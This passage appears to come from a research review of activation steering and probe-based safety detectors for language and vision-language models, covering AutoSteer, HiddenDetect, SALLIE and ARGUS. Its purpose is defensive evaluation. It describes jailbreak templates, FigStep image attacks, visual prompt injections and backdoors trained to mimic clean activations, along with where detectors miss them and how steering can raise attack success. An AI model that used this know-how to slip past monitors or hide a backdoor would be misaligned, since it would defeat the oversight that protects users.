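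In their main experiment, they built difference-in-means vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They then altered each vector by adding a random vector at right angles to it, and used automatic classifiers to score the replies. On average, the scores for the original and altered vectors differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. In a second test, they compared each original vector with the direction along which the same activations varied most. The two often pointed in very different directions, but their scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

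Such small differences could also arise if neither vector changed the trait much. The output scores are less favourable to the theory. In Qwen, steering for formality moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a right-angled vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this second shift is smaller than the distance of 57.8 between the outputs of the original vector and those of a random one. But replacing one vector with another removes the first vector's effect as well as adding the second's. If the random vector also shifts the outputs by 40.9, at right angles to the original shift, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance of √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60, which is close to the measured 57.8. So the added vector seems to have changed the outputs about as much as any random vector would, in ways that the classifiers didn't register.

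The experiments therefore support the claim that many different vectors can have nearly the same effect on a measured trait, which is looser than the theorem. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found that vectors made from seven kinds of training prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Even given only the looser claim, we can't conclude that a vector is how the model represents harm just because it works.

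### What could narrow the choice

Venkatesh and Kurapath list three kinds of extra constraint that might restore a unique answer, but they tested none of them. The two-number example can illustrate each one.

Sparsity means preferring the vector with the fewest non-zero numbers, such as (1, 0) over (1, 5). This works only if the model stores the concept in a few of the vector's numbers.

The independence assumption is that different concepts vary separately. Suppose the second number tracks formality, and the harmful requests in the training data were more formal than the harmless ones. The difference in means would then be (1, 5). In balanced data, where harm and formality vary independently, the difference in the second number would average out to zero.

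Invariance means keeping only what stays the same across several datasets. If one dataset gives (1, 5) and another gives (1, −3), we keep only the first number.

Even with these constraints, "the model's own representation" could mean two things. If harmful requests always produce (1, 5), then (1, 5) describes what the model computes, while (1, 0) describes the part that affects its reply. A company that claims to have found the representation should specify which it means.

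Another option is to consider only vectors that the model itself adds to its activations. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by looking at both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. In open models, these vectors steered about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This approach limits the candidates to a finite list and gives some evidence of what normally triggers each one. Several neurons could still have the same effect, so the choice between them may remain open.

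### When steering fails

A steering vector that works on average may do nothing for some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Braun studied why some behaviours are harder to steer than others, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two geometric measures predicted how reliable steering would be.

Steering is likely to be less reliable when the training examples differ in the direction they give. Each pair has one example with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average of the differences between their activations. Suppose one dataset gives the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), while another gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both average to (1, 0). The cosine similarity between each difference and the average, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles,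 is 0.995 in the first dataset. It is only 0.45 in the second, where the average describes neither pair well.

The second measure is how well the steering direction separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. A common way to express this is

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average positions along the direction and σ is the spread within each group. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives d′ = 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives d′ = 1 and a lot of overlap. Steering was more reliable for the better-separated behaviours.

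A company can calculate both measures before it steers anything, so they are useful for rejecting bad vectors early. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This explanation fits the results, but badly chosen or inconsistent training examples could also lower both measures.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives more direct evidence against the usual view that a direction stands for a concept, a longer vector means more of that concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four strengths he used. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated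 third task.

Hewitt's examples show that an engineer can't assume that doubling a vector's strength will produce more of the same behaviour. One could object that he optimised these vectors to behave strangely and that ordinary difference-in-means vectors may never do so. He replies that an average of activations isn't obviously more natural, and he invites critics to define "natural" precisely. His examples still don't establish how common the problem is in ordinary vectors.

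### The best detector may steer badly

An accurate probe's weights may be a poor direction for steering. Suppose a model's activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 for deceptive replies and 0 for honest ones, and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers s exactly, but steering along those weights changes n as well as s. The difference in means, (1, 0), is a worse detector because it leaves the noise in, but steering along it changes only s.

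Which vector steers better depends on what the later layers compute. If they use only the first number, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises it by 1, while a push of the same length along (1, −1) raises it by only 0.71. If they subtract the noise as the probe does, (1, −1) steers better, because it raises s by 1.41 and (1, 0) raises it by 1. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy which case applies.

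Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared detection and steering directly in October. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and three behaviours: deception, recognising high-stakes situations, and sycophancy. To measure steering, they had the model read a transcript without the behaviour and asked it whether the behaviour was present. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The effect of steering is

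(D_steered − D_without)/(D_with − D_without)

If D is −0.8 for honest transcripts, 0.6 for deceptive ones and −0.1 for honest transcripts under steering, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, which means steering has moved the model's answer halfway from "honest" to "deceptive".

| Behaviour | Best detector on unfamiliar data (AUROC) | Best steering direction | Layer for detection | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
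| Deception | Linear probe (0.72) | Difference in means | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Linear probe (0.77) | Difference in means | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means at the last token (0.88) | Attention probe | 19 | 6–10 |

The sycophancy results may reflect the data more than sycophancy itself. The training replies followed a template and differed mostly in the final word, which an attention probe can weight more heavily than a plain average does. Bajwa and Poesio also never steered with the last-token direction, which was the best detector. They chose the layers using difference-in-means directions, which slightly favours those directions in the comparison. So the study doesn't show which method generally steers best, but it gives a company good reason to select its probe and its steering vector separately, as well as the layer for each.

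The choice of measure mattered even more. On unfamiliar conversations, difference-in-means steering at strength 2 moved the model's yes/no answers about whether the stakes were high by 1.34 on the scale above, more than the gap between the two kinds of transcript. But steering had little effect on the replies the model wrote itself, where a judge model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

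For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. At strength 1, the sycophancy rating of the model's written replies to false mathematical claims rose from about 1 to 9.42, while the yes/no measure fell to −0.92. The coherence of the replies fell from 9.21 out of 10 at strength 0.5 to 4.17 at strength 1 and 1 at strength 2. Each rating is the average of one judge's scores for only 24 replies, and nobody checked whether the judge agreed with people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bajwa and Poesio also tested only whether steering could induce a behaviour, whereas a safety tool more often has to suppress one.

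### Trying to switch off a backdoor

Suppressing a behaviour is harder when nobody knows what sets it off. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone trains into a model, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters (*Ghost Hunt*, November 24, 2026).

More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's refusal direction. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. The concern is that a user would find it hard to tell whether the uploader had also added a backdoor, since the weights already differ from the original.

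The researchers built a steering direction from six questions from Anthropic's earlier work on detecting backdoored models with probes. Steering along it worked no better than along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who needs this protection won't know the trigger.

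The comparison with random directions makes this negative result convincing. Without that comparison, a general disruption of the model could have been mistaken for a targeted fix. The result doesn't show that the probe is a bad detector.

Detection has limits here too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a benchmark of poisoned models and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself. An accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes backdoors trained to produce the same activations as a clean model even when the input contains the trigger. If that training succeeded fully, neither a probe nor a difference in means could detect the backdoor from those activations.

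### Side effects on safety

Even when a vector does what its developers want, it may also change how the model handles harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made difference-in-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none explicitly about refusal. They measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

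Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the model and the trait. The paper writes these changes as percentages, but they are differences between two rates. For example, Qwen2.5 14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak raised the rate to 80%. These are extreme cases. Across all traits and steering strengths, the average change in the same model was 3.3 points without a jailbreak, and 15.6 and 20.6 points with the two jailbreak templates.

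A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering towards it would affect attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect from a more compliant model, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less successful. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. The researchers derived the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and chose it for its ability to control refusal. Under one of the templates, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

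A vector that lowers attack success isn't necessarily good for safety overall. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights overlapped with the refusal direction and made attacks less successful, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

Li and colleagues next tried to repair the vectors by subtracting their overlap with the refusal direction, as ablation does with activations. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15–25%. It should have removed nearly all of the change if overlap with this one direction were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the component they removed. The overlap is still a useful warning sign that takes very little computation to measure, but a company can't assume that a vector is safe once the overlap is gone.

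A company may also want to change refusal on purpose, because its model refuses too many harmless requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal on four models. The table gives the results for difference in means. The training examples for this method included refusals of harmful requests, which were meant to keep the model refusing them. A safety score of 1 is perfect.

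| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety with jailbreaks fell in every model, but a company that looked only at the first two columns of results would probably approve the change for most of them. Tests of general knowledge and mathematics would also have raised few concerns. Safety with jailbreaks fell with the other four methods too. One of those methods made its steering vector perpendicular to a "true refusal" direction, much like the repair that Li and colleagues tried, but safety still fell by 25 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 9 to 12 points on the others.

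Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations, where harmful requests with a jailbreak lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 0 on some internal scale. A plain harmful request scores 5, a harmful request with a jailbreak scores 1.5, and a harmless request that sounds alarming scores 1. Steering that subtracts 2 from every score lowers them to 3, −0.5 and −1. The model still refuses the plain harmful request, but it answers both the harmless request and the one with the jailbreak.

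AutoSteer and similar systems push in the other direction, towards refusal, so their most obvious risk is over-refusal. They need the same range of tests, because the vectors in these studies often had effects that their names didn't suggest.

### Controls for a steering claim

Before claiming that a vector has a specific effect, the company should compare it with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. With 99 random vectors, a vector that is no different from them has a 1 in 100 chance of showing the largest effect. With only five, the chance is 1 in 6.

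Random vectors can be too weak a control, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others and a random vector mostly doesn't reflect this pattern. Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control. The company randomly reassigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" to the activations it used to build the steering vector, then recalculates the difference in means. The resulting vector comes from the same data but contains no consistent information about harm. It will usually be much shorter than the real vector, so the company has to scale it up to the same length before comparing the two.

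Both controls need testing at a range of positive and negative strengths. Hewitt's vector would look specialised for one task if tested at only one strength, and a single setting could also have been misleading for the sycophancy vector that Bajwa and Poesio tested. The control vectors must get the same choice of strengths as the company's own vector. If the company picks the best of seven strengths for its own vector but tests the random ones at only one, its vector has an unfair advantage. It should choose the strengths on separate data and report the final results on new requests, including harmless ones and jailbreaks.

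The tests should also include free-form answers. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, since a steered model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a usable paragraph. For an assistant that accepts photographs, the tests also need to include images, which none of the steering experiments described here used. The company could ask the steered model about the two bottles of cleaning fluid and check whether it explains the danger, refuses, or produces nonsense.

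## Detecting an unsafe image-and-text request and triggering a refusal

AutoSteer combines a probe with a steering step, as the company in the running example wants to do. Its three parts are a score that selects which layer to read, a probe that reads that layer, and a matrix that makes the model more likely to refuse. Wu and colleagues tested AutoSteer on images. They built one version for LLaVA-OV, a 7-billion-parameter model with a separate vision encoder, and another for Chameleon, an early-fusion model.

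### How AutoSteer chooses a layer

Wu and colleagues started with toxic requests from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs harmful text with harmless images. They converted each request into a safe one with similar grammar and names. At each layer, subtracting the safe request's activation from the toxic one's gives a contrast vector v. The layer's score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors:

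score(ℓ) = average of cos(v_i, v_j) over all pairs i ≠ j in a random batch

Suppose three contrast vectors at one layer are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so the layer's score is the average, 0.79. At another layer the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the score is 0.07. AutoSteer would read the first layer, because toxic and safe requests differ there in a more consistent way.

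A high score can reflect a shared difference other than safety. Suppose the conversion also made every safe request more polite, which adds (0, 3) to each contrast vector at the second layer. The vectors become (1, 3), (0, 4) and (−0.6, 3.8), the score rises to 0.94, and AutoSteer would choose the layer that best registers politeness. Matching the grammar and names reduces this risk but can't remove every unintended difference.

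The score was a reasonably good guide to where a probe would work. It selected layer 20 for LLaVA-OV and layer 24 for Chameleon. On LLaVA-OV, probes at layers 4 and 8 detected toxic text better than later ones but failed when only the image was toxic. Probes at layers 16 and 20 detected toxicity in those cases. On Chameleon, the probe at layer 16 was more accurate than those at deeper layers, and no layer gave a usable probe for toxic images.

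### The probe and the refusal matrix

The probe is a small network that computes 64 intermediate numbers from the activation x and combines them into one score:

score = σ(w₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues trained the probe on 3,000 toxic and 3,000 safe examples. On activations the size of Gemma 3 4B's, the probe would need about 164,000 multiplications. Doing these by hand would take 19 days, compared with seven hours for a linear probe.

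If the score exceeds 0.5, AutoSteer turns the steering on. The steering method, which comes from an earlier system called LM-Steer, doesn't add a vector to a hidden activation. To choose its next token, a language model compares its final activation c with a stored vector e for every token in its vocabulary. These stored vectors are the output embeddings, and each token's score is c·e. AutoSteer changes the embeddings:

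e′ = (I + εW)e

Here I is the identity matrix, ε is the steering strength and W is the refusal matrix. The token's score becomes c·e + ε(c·We). W was trained on toxic requests with the target reply "I am sorry, but I can't assist with that".

For example, let c = (1, 2), and let "Sure" have the embedding (2, 1) and "Sorry" the embedding (1, 1). Their dot products with c give scores of 4 and 3, so the model favours "Sure". Suppose We is (0, 0) for "Sure" and (1, 0) for "Sorry". Steering at a strength of 2 raises the score for "Sorry" to 5 and leaves "Sure" at 4, so the model now favours "Sorry".

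Transforming c just before the comparison would have the same effect. Either way, the steering happens after the last layer, so it doesn't change the activation the probe reads. It can affect later activations only through the words the model has already written.

A fall in attack success with AutoSteer is not evidence that the model itself uses the information the probe detects, because AutoSteer's matrix would produce the same refusals if a separate classifier or a person switched it on. Adding a vector at a middle layer at least tests whether activations there influence the reply.

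### What the tests found

Wu and colleagues compared AutoSteer with the unmodified models and with steering applied to every request. The figures are attack success rates:

| Where the harm is | LLaVA-OV, unmodified | Always steered | AutoSteer | Chameleon, unmodified | Always steered | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (VLSafe) | 60.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 67.8% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Text (ToViLaG+) | 44.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
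| Image | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
| Text and image | 30.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 56.1% | 9.4% | 14.3% |

These are large improvements on LLaVA-OV. On Chameleon's toxic images, AutoSteer reduced attack success only about a third as much as constant steering did, which suggests that the probe often failed to trigger. Even constant steering left 29.3% of those attacks successful, so a perfect probe wouldn't have stopped all of them.

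Wu and colleagues attribute the weak image results to Chameleon's poor awareness of visual danger. The training data may also matter, because they trained LLaVA-OV's refusal matrix on 3,000 additional toxic images, none of them from the test set, and didn't do the same for Chameleon. LLaVA-OV's refusal matrix therefore didn't have to generalise from harmful text to harmful images, although its probe did.

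GPT-4o classified the replies as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched human labels on all 100 replies that the researchers checked, but a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

AutoSteer left LLaVA-OV's accuracy unchanged at 61.8% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs, and at 48.4% on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge. Constant steering lowered accuracy by only 1.0 and 0.6 points, respectively. With 500 questions in each test, the probe therefore preserved about eight correct answers out of 1,000. Because steering barely affected accuracy even without the probe, these tests reveal little about whether the probe protects harmless users. Chameleon's accuracy on RealWorldQA also stayed the same, but it was only 6.0% before steering, so it could not have fallen much.

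### A test by another group

In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran AutoSteer on harmless requests that sound alarming. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, AutoSteer raised over-refusal from 4.0% to 62.4% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 89.3% on OR-Bench, two collections of such requests. Yet it lowered the success rate of FigStep attacks only from 59.3% to 55.0%. In a FigStep attack, the attacker writes a harmful request into an image above an empty numbered list and asks the model to fill in the list.

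A probe that responds mainly to alarming words in the text would produce this pattern, and the toxic training examples came from VLSafe, where the harm is always in the text. Park and colleagues were comparing AutoSteer with their own method, and they had to train AutoSteer's parts for LLaVA-1.5 themselves, so its developers might have got better results. They did try several thresholds but kept the original 0.5. Lower thresholds stopped more attacks but made the model less useful.

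When Park and colleagues ran the original implementation on LLaVA-OV, FigStep's success rate fell from 22.0% to 2.3%, but the model's score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, also fell, from 52.8 to 47.5. Wu and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on the same model, but their questions mostly needed a letter, a number or a "yes" or "no". MM-Vet is closer to the work of an assistant that answers in full sentences.

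### Safe and toxic examples that look different

AutoSteer's training pairs control for wording better than its test sets do. Wu and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy using RealWorldQA as the safe set and VLSafe or ToViLaG+ as the toxic set. RealWorldQA's questions have short factual answers, while in their examples of toxic images with safe text, the request is always "Please describe the given picture with details."

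A probe that gave every request for a description a high score could look perfect on this comparison. The 0% attack success rate for toxic images on LLaVA-OV doesn't rule this out, since steering every request also gave 0%. The failure of the early layers is slight evidence against this possibility, because the wording of the request is available there too. A direct test would give the model the same request with harmless images.

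Park and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the same question, "How can I make the item in the image?", about images of ordinary objects, such as chairs and clothing, and images of firearms and explosives. They measured how well the last-token activations separated the two groups by comparing the gap between the group averages with the spread within each group, much as d′ does. Separation was low across the layers. It was also low between FigStep images with harmful text, such as "Steps to traffic weapons of mass destruction", and images in the same format with harmless text, such as "Steps to make homemade pizza dough". Newer models may separate safe and unsafe requests better, since Zhang and colleagues' probes on Qwen3-VL-8B usually detected the unsafe combination of scene and request.

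In the experiment on LLaVA-1.5, a safety instruction alone didn't improve the separation, and it made the model more inclined to refuse both groups. Adding a short written description of the image did improve it. Park and colleagues built their own system, MoRAS, around this finding. The model first describes the image, and MoRAS then adds that description and a safety instruction to the request. It measures how closely the first three tokens of the resulting reply resemble a typical refusal, and converts this into a risk r between 0 and 1. Finally, it returns to the original request and steers the activation x towards p, the average activation during refusals:

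x′ = x + r(p − x)

An estimated risk (r) of 0.5 moves the activation halfway to a refusal. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this steering reduced FigStep's success rate to 2.8%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 4.0% to 7.2%. The risk estimate has to be good because steering harmless inputs toward refusal worsens the model's answers. Setting r = 0.75 for every input cut the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 6.2.

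An operator can also read the description. If it mentions "two bottles of water" when the photograph shows bleach and ammonia, the operator can see at least one thing that went wrong.

### How much of AutoSteer a person can inspect

An engineer can examine the score of every layer, the probe's training examples, its threshold and its output for each request. The refusal matrix acts on the final word scores, so the engineer can calculate exactly how much it raised "Sorry" and lowered "Sure" at any point in a reply. The engineer can also switch off the probe or the steering separately and see what changes, as in the comparison with constant steering.

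None of this shows why the probe gave its score. Its 64 intermediate numbers are unlabeled, and its output doesn't show whether the image, the request or the combination mattered. For the two bottles of cleaning fluid, AutoSteer's log might contain a score of 0.98, a note that steering was on and a higher score for "Sorry", but nothing about toxic gas. To find out whether the bottles mattered, the company could replace them with water bottles in the image and run the same request again.

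Wu and colleagues found that most of the probe's scores were close to 0 or 1, so they work as a switch but give little information about the degree of danger. In one of their examples, a request about the psychological harm caused by sexualised images of minors scored 0.0007, but the judge considered the model's reply unsafe. The probe may have correctly classified the request itself as harmless, but reading its score as a 0.07% risk would have been badly misleading. A second request, about a scientific study of racial and sexual stereotypes, scored 0.8677 and still got an unsafe reply.

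A score based only on the request can't account for what the model goes on to write. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the reply as it is generated, though only in text models. At a random 20% of steps, the system adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished reply and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the likelihood is high enough, the system stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. These checks require extra computation throughout the reply.

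The steering strength is no easier to interpret than the score. When Wu and colleagues asked for a way to steal skis without the owners noticing, moderate steering produced more detailed suggestions than no steering. Stronger steering made the model change the subject or refuse, but the reply could then become unsafe again at another setting. An operator therefore can't assume that increasing the strength will fix a harmful reply.

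On Chameleon, attack success stopped falling at a steering strength of about 0.15, roughly where the output began to lose coherence. When asked how to cause chaos with bananas, the model produced a string of warnings that bananas are dangerous. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count this as a successful defense, so evaluations should measure coherence as well as attack success.

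AutoSteer's overall structure can fairly be called interpretable, because someone can see which part triggered and how the last part changed the word scores. But this doesn't explain why a particular photograph and question counted as toxic, which is what matters most to a blocked user.

### Looking for words of refusal

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained probe with a list of words. They started with words that multimodal models use when they refuse harmful requests, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". They then applied the step that normally converts the final activation into word scores at every layer. They added any refusal words that ranked among the top five at any layer to the list, and repeated the process until few new ones appeared.

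The list becomes a vector r with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If h_ℓ holds the word scores at layer ℓ, the refusal signal at that layer is

F_ℓ = (h_ℓ·r)/(‖h_ℓ‖‖r‖)

If the vocabulary is "sorry", "dangerous", "cake" and "sure", r is (1, 1, 0, 0). Word scores of (3, 1, 0, 0) give a signal of 0.89, and scores of (0, 1, 3, 1) give 0.21. HiddenDetect computes the area under the curve of these signals across a range of layers and flags the request if the area exceeds a threshold. It doesn't steer the model, so the company would have to supply the refusal.

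The method, which Jiang and colleagues call training-free, trains no weights but needs a few labelled safe and unsafe examples to choose the layers. The chosen range contains the layers where the average gap between unsafe and safe examples is bigger than at the last layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29.

HiddenDetect is the easiest of the detectors compared here to question, because anyone can read its 20 listed words. They include "illegal" and "harmful", but also "caution", "dangerous" and "warning", and some puzzling ones such as "Subject". A good answer to the question about mixing cleaning fluids would contain several of the warning words. If the model is about to explain the danger, HiddenDetect might treat that helpful reply as a refusal and flag the request. The company can see this risk from the list alone and test for it, which it couldn't do with AutoSteer's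 64 numbers.

Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1, and the number of refusals among harmless requests with alarming words rose from 33 to 47. This is some evidence that those layers affect refusal, though a comparison with layers outside the range would have made it more convincing. It doesn't show that the listed words are the reason.

Detection worked well on LLaVA-1.6-7B, with an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful images, and 0.846 on FigStep. The harmless examples for both came from MM-Vet, so they differed from the harmful ones in format as well as safety. On XSTest, where harmless and harmful text requests sound more alike, the AUROC was 0.868.

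A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks when its threshold is set to allow very few false alarms. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested HiddenDetect on the same model with a threshold meant to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 harmless inputs. HiddenDetect raised no false alarms on the test images, but it missed all 200 FigStep images and 91% of visual prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an image to take control of the model. Jiang and colleagues didn't design HiddenDetect for prompt injections, but they did test it on FigStep.

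### Comparing a request with stored examples

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues developed at the software company Intuit, compares each new input with about 65,000 stored examples, 20,000 of them malicious. At each layer, it finds the k stored examples whose last-token activations are most similar to the new one's. The layer's score is the fraction of these neighbours that are malicious, and SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers:

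score = (1/|L|) Σ_{ℓ∈L} (malicious neighbours at layer ℓ)/k

Suppose SALLIE looks at five neighbours of an image in each of three layers and finds that five, four and three of them are malicious. The image's score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, so SALLIE would flag it at a threshold of 0.613 but not at 0.90.

Those two thresholds come from the most striking result in the study. Azov and colleagues chose the number of neighbours, the layer range and a threshold of 0.90 for images using Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5, and then applied them to Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in its family. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

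F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. With the original threshold, F1 on images was 0.68. If there were no false alarms, SALLIE missed nearly half the attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.613 using separate validation data raised F1 to 0.98. The activations already separated attacks from harmless inputs, but the original threshold was too high.

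Resetting the threshold didn't help every model. The table gives F1 on images for the original settings, for a new threshold alone, and after the researchers had chosen every setting anew for that model:

| Model | Original settings | New threshold only | All settings chosen anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
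| SmolVLM2 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

More tuning made Phi-3.5 slightly worse. Its false alarms rose from none to 49 among 460 harmless test images, or 10.7%, against a target of at most 0.1%. One small source had false alarms on 37% of its images, far more than the rest. The validation set contained only 1,000 harmless images, so the 0.1% limit allowed a single false alarm, and one or two unusual pictures could decide the threshold. A company that wants a rate this low needs many more harmless images, taken from its own users' uploads.

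A new threshold also can't correct every effect of adding an image. D'Incà and colleagues re-centre the activations to reduce the modality offset, but the model still refuses some safe inputs.

SALLIE's F1 of 0.98 on Gemma 4 depends heavily on the mix of test images, 58% of which were attacks. It caught 623 of 646 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 460 harmless images. If only one upload in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.23.

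The two groups of images also looked different. The attacks were mostly printed text or screenshots, while the harmless images came from visual question answering benchmarks. SALLIE could have done well partly by recognising pictures full of instructions. On text, where many of the harmless and malicious examples came from matched sources, its F1 on Gemma 4 was only 0.79. This is consistent with that explanation, but text attacks may also be harder to detect. Settling the question would require testing SALLIE on harmless instructions in the same visual format as the attacks.

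An unfamiliar image format can also make a detector miss attacks. Azov and colleagues rendered the 140 Astra text attacks as images in a style absent from the stored examples. With all settings chosen for Gemma 3, SALLIE missed every attack, even though its overall F1 on images was 0.83. On Phi-3.5, it caught all 140.

Stored examples offer an explanation that a trained probe lacks. When SALLIE flags a photograph, an operator could look up the stored examples most similar to it. If they all show chemical weapons instructions, the alarm looks plausible. If they are all white pages with numbered lists, the layout may have triggered it. The operator can't prove from these examples which feature made them similar, but can use them to decide what to change in the next test.

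### Pushing only as far as the boundary

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed *ARGUS* to counter prompt injections in images, video and audio. They point out that an injected instruction needn't be harmful in itself. It might tell the model to print an advertisement. A probe for harm would miss this, and steering the model towards refusal would be the wrong response. *ARGUS* instead tries to keep the model following the user's request.

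One probe first decides whether the input contains an injected instruction. If it does, ARGUS steers activations in the middle layers while the model writes. For this it uses probes that distinguish following the user from following the attacker, and it subtracts a multiple α of a probe's weights w from the activation a. The aim is to bring the raw score w·a + b down to −τ, where τ is a safety margin. Each unit of α lowers the score by ‖w‖², so the amount needed is

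α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ)/‖w‖²)

The earlier probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gives the activation (1.5, 0.5) a raw score of 1.5. With τ = 0.5, α is (1.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.4, which moves the activation to (0.7, 0.9) and lowers its score to the target of −0.5. The push has a length of 0.89, and a push in any other direction would have to be longer to reach the same score. If the score is already below −0.5, α is zero and the activation stays the same.

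This is the smallest push that satisfies the probe, which isn't necessarily the smallest that changes the model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the replies, using Qwen2-VL 7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio 7B for sound:

| Input | Attacker's instruction carried out | User's request answered correctly | Same request without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1% → 0.1% | 30.9% → 46.3% | 49.6% |
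| Video | 28.2% → 0.1% | 25.4% → 37.8% | 37.6% |
| Audio | 12.6% → 0.0% | 45.6% → 58.0% | 65.7% |

ARGUS recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks and added only 3 to 6 milliseconds per input. Calculating the steering strength contributed little to the recovery. Using a fixed strength lowered correct answers by 0.4 points for images and 0.8 for audio, and raised them by 0.2 for video. Searching for a steering direction that did less damage to the model's answers helped more, adding 1.4 to 3.6 points.

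The result also doesn't identify a single direction that the model uses to represent whose instructions to follow. Lu and colleagues trained further probes at right angles to the first, and for every type of input at least two of the probes were over 95% accurate. The direction ARGUS uses is a mixture of such probes, which the researchers optimised for correct answers. A person can inspect the proportions, but they have no obvious meaning.

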